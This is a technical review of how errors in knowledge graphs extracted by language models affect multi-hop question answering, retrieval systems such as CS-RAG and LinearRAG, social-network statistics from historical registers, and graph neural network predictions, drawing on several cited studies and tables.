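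This is only indirect evidence for storing a score with every triple. The scores in *Double-Calibration* rate how well a path fits a question. Belle is Snoopy's sibling, so the path's low score doesn't reflect a false fact, and a false triple on a well-chosen path would get a high score. The benchmarks also use an existing graph, not one that a language model wrote. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and may use the scores differently from current models.

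*MedKGent* does score each triple, and its graph improved the answers of five language models on seven sets of medical questions. On one set, taken from US medical exams, the model that gained the most went from 59.9% to 68.3%. But the system picks the five most relevant triples for each question without considering their scores, and the comparisons were with no graph or with an older medical graph. The scores helped decide what went into the graph, so they may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the additional facts.

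People also seem to benefit from calibrated scores. Safavi and colleagues had annotators complete triples with the help of a model's predictions, and the annotators were faster and more accurate when they saw these scores next to the predictions.

Nobody seems to have counted how many released graphs include confidence scores. *MedKGent* says confidence estimation is rarely part of building graphs with language models, but gives no figure. Among the older web-derived graphs, Probase also represents its facts with probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024). Knowledge Vault has the most thoroughly tested scores of any graph described here, but it was a proprietary Google dataset. The *MedKGent* graph is public, and each of its triples has a confidence score, the identifiers of the supporting abstracts and the date of the latest one.

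## How wrong facts affect multi-step question answering

Errors in a graph should do the most damage on multi-hop questions, where one wrong triple can spoil an answer that depends on several. By arithmetic alone, a graph in which 94.5% of triples are true would support about 84% of three-step answers, and a graph with 75.5% would support 43%. Measured results depend at least as much on how a system uses the triples as on how many are true. In one experiment, a retrieval system's score fell by more than half when a weak model built the graph instead of a strong one. Another system, which often goes back to the source text, lost less than four points.

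### The arithmetic of a chain

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, give an example with three linked facts:

- (iPhone 13, powered by, A15 Bionic)
- (A15 Bionic, designed by, Apple Inc.)
- (Apple Inc., headquartered in, Cupertino)

To find the headquarters of the company that designed the iPhone 13's chip, a program needs all three. The chance that all of them are right is

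P(all right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given the first) × P(third right, given the first two)

If errors are independent, each triple is right with probability p, the graph's precision, so a chain of k triples is right with probability pᵏ. The table sets p to the share of triples that judges rated true, which was 0.945 for GPTKB 2.0 and 0.755 for GPTKB 1.5.

| Steps | Precision 0.945 | Precision 0.755 |
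|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

These figures count a triple as an error even if judges rated it plausible or couldn't verify it. If only triples rated false count as errors, the three-step results rise to 0.94 and 0.52.

If errors are not independent, precision only sets limits on the probability that a chain is right. Suppose each of the three facts is right in 90 of 100 chains. The errors spoil 30 chains if they always fall in different ones, which gives a probability of 0.7, but only 10 if they always fall in the same ones, which gives 0.9. In general, a chain of k facts with precision p is right with a probability between 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. Independent errors would give 0.73 in this example, close to the lower limit. For precision 0.755, the range is much wider, from 0.265 to 0.755.

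Real errors probably cluster, so they affect fewer chains than the same number of scattered errors would. A false merge, for example, corrupts many triples on one node, but those errors affect only the chains that pass through that node.

The effect of missing triples also compounds with each step. Claude Sonnet 5 found 22.3% of the facts in the Re-DocRED documents. If omissions were independent and each fact appeared in only one document, about one in 90 three-step chains would be complete (0.223³ ≈ 0.011). The real share should be higher because large collections usually repeat important facts, but a missing triple can easily be a bigger problem than a false one.

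### Why real answers differ from the estimate

A model can still answer correctly when one chain of facts contains an error if the graph has another route to the answer. If two independent routes each have a 0.43 probability of being right, the probability that at least one is right is 0.68, but the model still has to pick the right one. Many systems also give the model the source passages, where it may find the correct fact.

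An error in the graph may also do no harm when the model can answer the question without the graph. Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini without any documents on three sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. Its responses contained the right answer for 38.9% of the questions in HotpotQA, 36.3% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.6% in MuSiQue.

A model's own knowledge seems to protect it less against false claims in a graph than against false claims in text. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents with deliberately false statements, given either as text or as a graph that GPT-4o-mini had built from them. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly with no documents, 71% with the text, and 11% with the graph and a closely similar prompt. It flagged errors in the material in 77%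 of cases with the text and 16% with the graph.

Other prompts gave accuracies between 0% and 35% with the graph. The lowest came from a prompt that told the model to answer from the documents, so that score partly reflects the model following instructions. The highest came from a prompt that combined the documents with the model's own knowledge. With that prompt, the model flagged every error and reportedly corrected 86% of them, which is hard to reconcile with 35% accuracy.

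This is the closest available evidence on whether models trust a graph more than text, though it is indirect. Building the graph may also have removed correct statements and context that would have helped the model notice a false claim. When the sources were sound, graphs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions that required combining several documents from 82% with plain text to as much as 88%.

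Retrieval can also make results worse than the arithmetic predicts, because it picks triples that resemble the question rather than picking at random, and a plausible false triple may resemble the question more than a true one does. In another example from Ma and colleagues, a sentence states that Jeremy Renner was nominated for the Academy Award for Best Actor, but the triple records only that he is "associated with" the award. A search for winners could return him. If the next step is to find the winner's birthplace, the program then looks up Renner's instead. Ma and colleagues call this retrieval drift. When the right triple is missing, a ranking program still returns the highest-ranked of those that remain, and the resulting chain can look complete.

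### Five graphs from the same documents

To see which errors cause this, Ma and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the three benchmarks and checked by hand whether the extracted triples captured the relation needed at each step. Different models made the same kinds of error in different proportions. A model can distort a fact by making a relation too vague, reversing its meaning, or connecting two names only because they appear in the same sentence, as in (Trier, related to, Bonn) from a sentence about where Karl Marx was born and where he studied. It can also omit a whole triple or a qualifier such as a date.

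The next experiment measured the effect on answers. Five models built graphs from the same documents with the same prompt and procedure, and five retrieval systems answered 1,000 questions per benchmark from each graph. The weakest builder was Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and the newest was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. F1 here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. The table gives each retrieval system's lowest and highest F1 across the five graphs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

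| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 2.4–9.7 | 10.4–18.4 | 4.8–28.2 |
| HippoRAG2 | 17.6–43.1 | 47.8–60.3 | 22.8–66.2 |
| GFM-RAG | 17.4–40.9 | 60.2–76.9 | 28.5–70.4 |
| NeuroPath | 22.8–44.4 | 60.0–73.2 | 34.2–66.2 |
| CS-RAG | 41.9–45.6 | 68.8–71.6 | 66.4–70.6 |

Every system did worst with the graph from Qwen3-1.7B. CS-RAG, which Ma and colleagues designed, varied least, but it didn't always score highest. On 2WikiMultihopQA with the GPT-4o-mini graph, GFM-RAG scored 76.9 and CS-RAG scored 71.0.

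The smallest model accounts for much of the range in scores. HippoRAG2's F1 on MuSiQue rose from 17.6 with Qwen3-1.7B to 31.5 with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, then to 37.8 with Llama 3.1 70B, 42.2 with GPT-4o-mini and 43.1 with Gemini. The gains are smaller among the higher-scoring models, so a developer who already uses a capable model may gain little from switching to a better one. None of the five is a current leading model, so the test can't show whether a stronger model would raise the score further.

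LightRAG's very low scores are probably due more to the measure than to its graph, because F1 penalises long answers. When Zhuang and colleagues counted any answer that contained the reference answer as right, LightRAG got 60.3% of HotpotQA questions right.

### How CS-RAG decides when to leave the graph

CS-RAG first has a language model split the question into steps with blanks. For the iPhone question, the first step is (iPhone 13, powered by, ?chip). The model also writes a few alternative wordings for each relation. The program finds nodes whose names match "iPhone 13", collects the triples around them and keeps those whose relations best match the wordings. A second model scores how well each triple fits the step, and the program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

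It then calculates the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the shares. If three candidates have shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, N is 1/0.815 ≈ 1.2, so there is effectively one candidate. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, N is about 2.9 and no candidate clearly leads. Ma and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 for MuSiQue, 1.6 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.0 for HotpotQA. The top share is always at least 1/N, so a limit of 1.5 guarantees that the leading candidate has at least two thirds of the total.

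If a step passes, its candidates become the starting points for the next step. If the step fails, the program discards its candidates and searches the source passages instead. For example, if the graph had no triple for who designed the A15 Bionic, the triples around the chip would all fit the step poorly, and their scores would probably be close together. The program would then search for a passage that names the designer.

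The answering model receives source passages in both cases. When a step passes, it receives the passages that the selected triples were extracted from. The triples never reach the model as evidence, so the graph helps find passages, like an index in a book. A false triple can still lead to the wrong passage, but the triple about Einstein's Nobel Prize would lead to the original sentence, where the model could read the word "not".

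The test measures how decisive the scores are, not whether the candidates are true. If a step has only one candidate, that candidate has a share of 1 and passes even if it is false. GPT-4o-mini judged that between 82.5% and 95.2% of the passing steps had at least one correct candidate, depending on the graph and benchmark. That standard is lenient because the program keeps up to five or seven triples per step.

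CS-RAG also handles bad graphs largely by searching text instead. On MuSiQue, only 13.8% of steps passed with the graph from Qwen3-1.7B, so the system used text search for the other 86%. Even with the best graph, more than half of the steps failed. The text search covers only the passages that the benchmark supplies with each question. Searching a company's whole archive would be much harder, and CS-RAG would probably be less stable.

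Changing the limit shows how much the text search contributes. On MuSiQue with the GPT-4o-mini graph, a stricter limit sent more steps to the text and improved the answers:

| Limit on N | Steps that passed | F1 | Retrieval time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25.6% | 47.9 | 8.8 s |
| 1.5 | 44.9% | 45.1 | 6.3 s |
| 1.8 | 57.7% | 42.1 | 5.8 s |
| 2.4 | 80.9% | 35.2 | 3.3 s |

The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where F1 fell from 72.1 to 62.4 as the limit rose. On these two benchmarks, relying on the graph mainly saved time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, the graph improved the answers, with F1 rising from 66.2 at the strictest limit to a peak of 71.0 at a limit of 1.6.

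A poor graph also makes each question slower to answer. On MuSiQue, CS-RAG took 10.7 seconds per question with the weakest graph and 8.1 seconds with the one from Gemini. A developer who saves money on extraction may therefore spend some of it later on answering questions.

Ma and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system, one at a time, and tested it on HotpotQA:

| Version of CS-RAG | F1, graph from GPT-4o-mini | F1, graph from Qwen3-14B |
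|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| No steps, one search for the whole question | 64.0 | 59.3 |
| No test and no text search for failed steps | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| No matching of relations | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| Fixed cut-off on the top score instead of N | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Entropy (another measure of spread) instead of N | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Every change except the switch to entropy lowered scores more on the weaker graph. Splitting the question into steps mattered slightly more than the test and the text search together. Replacing N with a simple cut-off lowered scores by 3 to 4.5 points, so even a crude rule for when to return to the text keeps part of the benefit. The ablation did not include Qwen3-1.7B, where the text search presumably matters most.

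### Experiments that add errors on purpose

Comparing builders shows the effect of real errors but doesn't control how many there are, so Ma and colleagues also damaged the GPT-4o-mini graphs, altering each triple with a probability of 10% to 50%. In one version they distorted triples, for example by changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris or turning "mother of" into "child of". In another they deleted triples or removed dates and places from them. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly constant. The other systems' scores fell, and fell faster when the damage was close to the entities in the question than when it was spread over the whole graph.

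The design favours CS-RAG because the researchers damaged only the triples and left the source passages intact. A system that reads the passages can recover from almost any such error.

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) gave models facts from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and asked open-ended questions such as why Nixon resigned in 1974. They scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. With the undamaged graph, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50% to between 68% and 71%, depending on how the program selected facts. This gain may be inflated because the graph and the scoring both relied on Wikipedia.

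The researchers then damaged a growing share of the graph by swapping relations between triples, replacing relations, redirecting triples to other entities or deleting them. When the program supplied single triples or paths, the answers stayed better than those of a model without a graph until the damage reached about 50%, or about 40% when relations were replaced. The damage affected answers less when the program supplied a connected subgraph, perhaps because the surrounding facts make an odd triple easier to recognise.

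The kind of question helps explain this tolerance. A paragraph about Einstein might state 20 separate facts. If each is right with probability 0.9, then on average 18 are right and the answer scores 90%. One wrong fact doesn't make the others wrong, as it can in a chain. But all 20 are right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), which matters to a reader who needs every statement to be right.

Sui and colleagues consider damage of 50% unlikely in practice, because the volunteers who maintain graphs like Wikidata keep correcting them. Graphs written by models don't get those corrections. The best extractor in the Re-DocRED test had a precision of 0.528, so nearly half of its checkable triples were wrong by that benchmark's strict standard. Many of the triples marked wrong had a defensible relation or were missing from the answer key, so they should affect answers less than random damage at the same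 rate.

The smallest loss comes from a test with added noise. In *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model write 30 irrelevant or false paths for each question and added them to the paths retrieved from Freebase. F1 fell from 70.75 to 68.81 on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, and from 54.95 to 53.72 on CWQ, whose questions need up to four steps. The answering model was a version of Llama 2 (2023) fine-tuned on questions from both benchmarks. A filter that removed poor paths after retrieval raised F1 to 73.01 and 55.67, above the results without added noise.

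That improvement suggests the original paths already contained a lot of useless material. In 16.89% of cases, the model gave a better answer without the graph than with it. Freebase is mostly correct, so irrelevant facts probably caused more of these failures than false ones did, which means a graph can make answers worse even when all its triples are true.

### Whether random noise resembles extraction errors

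These experiments are weak evidence about graphs that models write, because random noise differs from real extraction errors in several ways.

Guo and colleagues added false paths but left the correct ones in place, so the model only had to choose between them. When an extractor misreads a sentence, however, the false triple usually replaces the true one. When it skips a sentence, the graph gets no triple from it, true or false. Ma and colleagues and Sui and colleagues came closer to this second case by deleting triples at random.

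Random errors are also often easy to recognise. Redirecting a triple to a random entity may produce something like (iPhone 13, powered by, Kyoto), which few models would rate as plausible. Sui and colleagues describe their replacement relations as wrong but similar in meaning, yet their formula picks the relation that a scoring model rates least plausible. Real errors tend to be plausible, as when GPT-4.1 placed a congressman in the wrong district. Ma and colleagues imitated real errors better by copying error types they had seen in real graphs and, where possible, replacing an entity with another of the same type.

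If a program alters 10% of triples at random, the errors are independent, so the neighbours of a false triple are usually correct and may contradict it. By contrast, a language model that misreads a standard phrase does so in every document that contains it, and the resulting false triples support each other. Extractors also make more mistakes on facts spread over several sentences, so questions that depend on such facts are more likely to be answered wrongly than the average precision suggests.

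A fair test would compare random and real errors at the same error rate. Cai and O'Connor compared the effects of simulated and real errors on network statistics, but none of these question-answering studies matched the error rates. The small losses show that a model can ignore irrelevant or absurd additions when the correct facts are also present, but not that it can answer correctly without them.

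### What correct triples are worth

A more direct approach is to start with triples that people extracted and replace them with a model's. In *Dissecting GraphRAG* (2026), Nishida, Munne and colleagues did this with 1,500 medical abstracts and 4,051 Wikipedia articles that annotators had already turned into triples. They generated 384 questions from each set. One medical question is which chemicals induce the diseases that the drug clonazepam also induces. Such questions have 40 correct answers on average. The score, answer recall, is the share of correct answers that appear in the response.

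The experiment compared the hand-made triples with triples from small models trained for the task and triples from GPT-4o-mini, which received only a few examples. GPT-4o then answered the questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Source of the triples | Medical: relation precision / recall | Medical: answer recall | Wikipedia: relation precision / recall | Wikipedia: answer recall |
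|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 100 / 100 | 11.7 | 100 / 100 | 18.3 |
| Small trained models | 66.0 / 70.2 | 7.7 | 66.5 / 58.9 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.2 / 90.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 / 18.7 | 14.5 |

The answer scores are low because these tests used standard GraphRAG settings. With the best settings, hand-made triples gave an answer recall of 56.7% on the medical questions and 26.7% on the Wikipedia questions. Replacing them with GPT-4o-mini's triples reduced recall to 28.0% and 21.1%, respectively.

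On the medical questions, the small trained models did better than GPT-4o-mini despite their lower relation recall. Nishida and colleagues take this as evidence that precision matters as well as coverage. But GPT-4o-mini's 90.2% relation recall is misleading. The model found only 80.8% of the medical names, so the relation test must have supplied the correct names. To recover a triple, the full process must find two names, match both correctly to a medical dictionary (89.5% accurate) and identify the right relation. If these steps are independent, the share of triples recovered is 0.808² × 0.895² × 0.902 ≈ 0.47. This estimate is rough, since the model has more than one chance to find a name that appears several times, but it suggests that missing triples explain much of the loss.

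In the Wikipedia results, answer recall fell by less than four points, even though only about one in ten of GPT-4o-mini's relations was right and the share of necessary triples that retrieval found dropped from 45.1% to 5.6%. GPT-4o probably answered many of these questions from memory. Its memory is likely to be less useful for lists of rare side effects, which may be why the medical scores fell more. Memory would help even less with questions about a company's internal documents.

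Two features of the design bias the results in opposite directions. The researchers generated the questions from the hand-made triples, so the hand-made graph is guaranteed to contain every correct answer, which gives it an advantage. But answer recall doesn't penalise wrong answers. A response that listed five harmless drugs along with the right ones would score just as well, so the score may miss much of the damage from false triples.

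Two retrieval choices each lowered answer recall on the medical questions about as much as replacing the annotators with GPT-4o-mini did. Even with hand-made triples, recall fell from 56.7% to 24.4% when the system retrieved large clusters of connected nodes, as Microsoft's GraphRAG does, instead of small groups around each node. It fell to 33.5% with GPT-4o-mini summaries of the small groups instead of their triples in a fixed format. The summaries left out facts and sometimes added false ones. On the Wikipedia questions, the effects were only 3.8 and 0.2 points.

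### Retrieval without relations

If systems do better when they read the passages, the relations in the graph may not be worth extracting. Zhuang and colleagues argue that they aren't, because shared names provide most of the connections between passages and a language model can read a relation in the original sentence when it needs it.

The LinearRAG system links names only to the sentences and passages that mention them. It finds the names with a small language-processing program and does not use a large language model to build the graph.

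For the iPhone question, LinearRAG would first give the node "iPhone 13" a score of, say, 1. It would then compare every sentence with the question. If a sentence about the phone's A15 Bionic chip has a similarity of 0.8, the chip's node gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A sentence about Apple designing the chip, with a similarity of 0.6, then gives Apple 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Scoring stops when no new entity scores above a threshold, usually within four rounds. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, then ranks the passages by how strongly they connect to the high-scoring entities. The answering model reads the top five.

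Zhuang and colleagues compared LinearRAG with plain passage search and eight other graph-based systems, again with 1,000 questions from each multi-hop benchmark. The table shows the percentage of responses to these questions that contained the right answer. The medical questions need longer answers, so for them it shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Benchmark | Plain search, five passages | Best other graph system | LinearRAG |
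|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 55.7 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.6 | 66.8 | 70.2 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Medical questions | 61.7 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

LinearRAG's lead over the best other system is only 1.4 to 3.4 points, and the smallest differences could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that leaving out relations did no measurable harm on these benchmarks. It also let LinearRAG index the 2WikiMultihopQA documents in about 4 minutes with no language-model tokens, while HippoRAG2 needed 19 minutes and 6.2 million tokens.

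LinearRAG beat plain search by 22 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the links themselves helped. On the medical questions, plain search did better than all eight graph systems other than LinearRAG. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to wrong relations and irrelevant passages that the graph brings in.

When Ma and colleagues stopped comparing relations with the question in CS-RAG, F1 on HotpotQA fell by 3.4 points with the GPT-4o-mini graph and 4.2 points with the Qwen3-14B graph. Relations can therefore still help a program find the right passage, even when some of them are wrong, as long as the answering model reads the passage itself.

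Dropping relations removes only one source of error. A program that links passages by name can still confuse two people called Maria Garcia, and the answering model can still misread a sentence. LinearRAG's graph is also useful only for finding text. Listing a drug's side effects or counting a country's Nobel laureates directly from the graph would require the relations it leaves out.

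## Statistics and predictions computed from a faulty graph

A question-answering system can return to the source text when the graph is inadequate, but a statistic is computed from the triples alone. Errors affect some statistics much more than others. In the most detailed test so far, the average number of clubs per person was only 7% too low in the least accurate graphs, but the number of disconnected pieces in the same graphs was 3.7 times the true figure. Random false triples usually do limited harm to predictors trained on a graph, but graphs with real extraction errors have given clearly worse results.

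### Fifteen social registers

In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor used social registers, directories of prominent families that list the clubs each person belonged to. Every triple has the form (person, member of, club). The 15 registers come from three books. One covers Denver in 1931, another covers Rhodesia in 1963, and the third, from 1951, has a section for each of 13 southern US states, which are counted as separate registers. The Denver register has 358 people, 248 clubs and 1,352 memberships.

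Four text-recognition systems converted the scanned pages to text, and seven language models from 2024 extracted the triples, so each register has 28 extracted graphs to compare with a correct one. To make the correct graphs for *Relation Extraction Across Entire Books to Reconstruct Community Networks* (Cai, McQuade and colleagues, 2025), two researchers annotated the Denver book by hand. For the other books, one researcher wrote extraction rules, up to 540 lines of code long, and two others independently annotated about 200 triples per book. The rules reproduced all the memberships in these samples. A perfect score on 200 triples still allows an error rate of up to about 1.5%, but most of the language models had much higher error rates.

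### Misspelt, joined and mistaken names

Cai and O'Connor took 280 false links each from Denver, Tennessee and Rhodesia and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the false link | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small misspelling within a word | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one wrong word in a name | 6% | 26% | 23% |
| Two names joined into one | 19% | 0% | 18% |
| Wrong name from the text, already in the graph | 4% | 49% | 28% |
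| Wrong name from the text, not in the graph | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Invented name | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Wholly invented names account for at most 4% of the false links, so an audit that looked only for made-up people and clubs would miss nearly all of the errors. In Tennessee, about half of the false links connect a person or club to the wrong existing node. This may be partly because the southern registers list a couple's clubs together, with a title such as "Mrs." marking a club that belongs to only one spouse. A model that overlooks the title will also link the club to the other spouse.

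A link to the wrong existing node doesn't change the number of nodes. All the other mistakes in the table add a node that shouldn't exist. They make up 96% of the false links in Denver, 51% in Tennessee and 72% in Rhodesia.

### How far the statistics were off

The researchers measured the effect on each statistic as relative bias:

relative bias = (value in the extracted graph − true value) / true value

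The true Denver graph has 11 components, which are pieces of the network with no path between them. If an extracted graph has 16, the relative bias is (16 − 11)/11 ≈ 0.45, an overcount of 45%. The table gives the average bias for graphs in four ranges of F1. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Communities are groups with more links inside them than to the rest of the network. In the co-membership network, two people are linked if they share at least one club.

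| Statistic | F1 0.92 or more | 0.84–0.92 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.40–0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | +46.7% | +71.6% | +179.2% | +269.7% |
| Communities | +12.6% | +25.6% | +71.7% | +133.7% |
| Density of the person–club network | −5.1% | −9.0% | −17.2% | −34.5% |
| Density of the co-membership network | −4.6% | −13.6% | −20.5% | −40.1% |
| Average shortest path | +1.1% | +3.2% | +4.3% | +10.7% |
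| Average clubs per person | −0.9% | −3.6% | −4.5% | −6.7% |
| Average members per club | −1.8% | −2.0% | −6.3% | −13.2% |

An average bias can look small because overestimates and underestimates cancel, so Cai and O'Connor also averaged the errors ignoring their signs. By that measure, most statistics were within about 8% of the truth when F1 was above 0.92, and they suggest this level as a guideline for choosing an extraction method. They name components and communities as exceptions, and their tables contain two more, the sizes of individual clubs (15% off on average) and the average size of the smaller components (11%). The sizes of the ten largest clubs were only 4% off. A historian could therefore use a graph of this quality to compare the largest clubs, but would count far too many separate social circles.

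A higher F1 also doesn't guarantee more accurate statistics from a particular graph. When Cai and colleagues switched to a better text-recognition system for the Rhodesia book, F1 for the triples from Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 76.8% to 83.7%, but the average error in the sizes of the ten largest clubs grew from 15% to 19%.

### Why misspelt names break up a network

A misspelt name creates a false split. Suppose a register has 100 people, 10 clubs and 200 memberships. There are 1,000 possible links, so the density is 0.2. A model misspells a club's name in ten memberships, differently each time. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95, and the graph still has 200 links. But it now has 20 clubs and 2,000 possible links, which halves the density to 0.1. The effect is smaller in the real registers, which have many more clubs.

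Each misspelt club in this example has a single member. If that person belongs to no other club, the person and the club form a separate component. Four such people would split one connected network into five components. The southern registers average about two clubs per person, so many of the people in them probably belong to only one.

Each mistake damages the co-membership network even more. Someone in a club of 50 has links to the 49 other members, and one misspelling of the club's name can remove all 49.

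By contrast, the misspelling doesn't change how many clubs the person belongs to, which helps explain why that average holds up so well. False and missing links can also cancel out, since a person wrongly listed in one club and left out of another still has the right number of clubs.

From one version of the Denver text, Llama 3 8B extracted a graph with 32.8% too many nodes and 1.2% too few links. Links can also grow faster than nodes. From the same text-recognition system's output for Tennessee, GPT-4o-mini produced 37.5% too many nodes and 53.8% too many links. Density can fall even then, because the number of possible links is the number of people times the number of clubs. If the numbers of people and clubs each grew by 37.5%, the possible links would grow by 89% and density would drop by about a fifth.

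In an earlier study of email networks, *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, Diesner, Evans and Kim also found that changing only the method of entity resolution can greatly change the results of an analysis.

### Whether simulated errors behave like real ones

Correct graphs are expensive to make, so researchers often introduce errors into a clean graph instead. Cai and O'Connor tested four ways to do this, each set to the precision and recall of the real extractions. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, for example, the program would keep 1,217 of Denver's 1,352 links and add 304 false ones.

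Two of the methods are common in the literature. One adds false links between random existing nodes, and the other is more likely to add them to nodes that already have many links. The researchers designed the other two methods to imitate the mistakes they had seen, by attaching false links to new nodes or moving links to misspelt copies of existing nodes. The table compares the average biases for graphs with an F1 below 0.76.

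| Errors | Components | Person–club density | Co-membership density | Density of clubs that share members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +270% | −35% | −40% | −43% |
| Random links | +4% | +25% | −27% | +117% |
| Random links that favour well-connected nodes | +419% | +18% | +25% | +106% |
| Links to new nodes | +504% | −63% | −77% | −70% |
| Misspelt copies | +1,539% | −66% | −82% | −83% |

The two common methods often get the direction of the error wrong. Both make the person–club network look too dense, when real extraction makes it too sparse. This happens because recall was usually higher than precision, so the program added more links than it removed, and because it could not add nodes.

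The tailored methods get the direction of the biases right but exaggerate their size. In Cai and O'Connor's table, links to new nodes inflate the biases by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, and only the component count for misspelt copies is more than four times too high. These figures contradict their statement that every statistic is exaggerated by four times or more. For the most accurate graphs, the density biases are roughly three to six times too large. One likely reason is that the simulation gives every false link a new node, whereas about half of the real false links in Tennessee led to nodes already in the graph.

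These results weaken any study that estimates the effect of extraction errors by damaging a clean graph at random, including the question-answering experiments that swap entities or relations. Random damage can't reproduce the fragmentation that misspelt names cause. The random methods sometimes underestimated the effect of errors, sometimes overestimated it and sometimes got its direction wrong, so their results can't be used as an upper or lower limit.

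### How far the register results apply

A social register is unusually easy material because its layout is regular and, with only one type of relation, a model can't confuse "founded" with "works for". Ordinary prose is much harder. Claude Sonnet 5's precision and recall on Re-DocRED give an F1 of about 0.31, below the lowest range in the register study. The strict answer key explains part of that low score, but there is no evidence that graphs from prose with dozens of relations come close to 0.92.

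The models are also old. Current ones probably misspell fewer names and read scans better, which would remove the largest source of error in the Denver graphs, but they may still attach a club to the wrong spouse. Because 13 of the 15 registers come from a single book, the threshold of 0.92 is based on only three styles of directory. Cai and colleagues have also published correct graphs for New York, Boston and Miami with up to 11 types of relation, so other researchers could test whether the biases hold in a more varied graph.

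### Graph networks that read extracted facts

Graph neural networks make predictions by representing each node as a list of numbers and updating that list using the node's neighbours. They depend on connections between nodes, so a fragmented graph should make their predictions less accurate.

*A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* compares two graphs extracted from the same 4,392 medical abstracts with a graph curated by experts. Neural networks sorted 1,032 medical terms found in all three graphs into eight types, after training on the correct types of a tenth of them. The best network was 71.2% accurate with the curated graph, compared with 56.5% and 59.4% with the extracted ones. The curated graph is fully connected as a single component, while the extracted graphs are split into 6,987 and 2,551 separate components.

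The results also depended on the choice of network. The simplest one, which ignores the type of relation, scored 66.2% with the curated graph but only 39.2% and 36.7% with the two extracted graphs. Networks that pass information in both directions along each link performed better. But the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from false triples. The curated graph has 1.26 million links, at least 12 times as many as either extracted graph, so missing facts may account for most of the difference.

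*Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) separates these effects slightly better, because its correct and extracted facts come from the same stories. It used a benchmark of short stories in which the task is to work out how two characters are related. If Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, working out that Ann is Carl's grandmother takes two steps. A small language model extracted the stated relationships, a program added the reverse of each one, and a graph network predicted the answer. The network was trained on chains of two to four steps and tested on chains of up to ten.

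The language models recovered on average about 71% of the true facts in each story. The network's accuracy was 60.69% with the correct facts and 24.88% with facts extracted by Gemma 3 4B. If each fact independently had a 0.71 chance of extraction, a two-step chain would be complete half the time, a four-step chain a quarter of the time and a ten-step chain 3% of the time.

The results by chain length only partly fit that calculation. When language models answered questions using the extracted facts and the network's predictions, most scored below about 5% on two-step questions. They did best at three or four steps, and accuracy fell on longer chains. Compounding may explain that fall, but it doesn't explain the low scores on two-step questions. Kelesis and colleagues suggest that stories with longer chains give the network more surrounding facts to work with.

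Faulty facts could also mislead the language model directly. Gemma 3 4B answered 13.45% of the questions correctly from the story alone and 1.64% when the prompt also contained its own extracted facts. With the story and the network's prediction it reached 19.75%, but adding the extracted facts lowered this to 14.98%. The extracted facts hardly affected Llama 3.2 3B. All the models in the study have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones would probably extract more of the facts.

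### Random and systematic errors in training data

Link predictors, the programs that infer missing triples, rank the possible answers. Their usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position. A right answer in first place counts as 1, and one in fourth place counts as 0.25.

Random noise usually lowers such scores only a little. The predictor in *DrKGC* (2025) lost 7.9% of its mean reciprocal rank when the researchers replaced a fifth of its training triples with random false ones. *Knowledge Graph Completion with Mixed Geometry Tensor Factorization* (2025) reports no significant loss from adding 10% random links. Both papers used a graph of English words. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues tested five methods on five datasets in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024) and also found that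 damage to the graph had little effect.

Other kinds of damage can be worse. *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025) combined random additions with deleted links, reversed links, swapped relations and false triples. Across these, the share of right answers in the top ten fell by an average of 19% to 33%, depending on the predictor.

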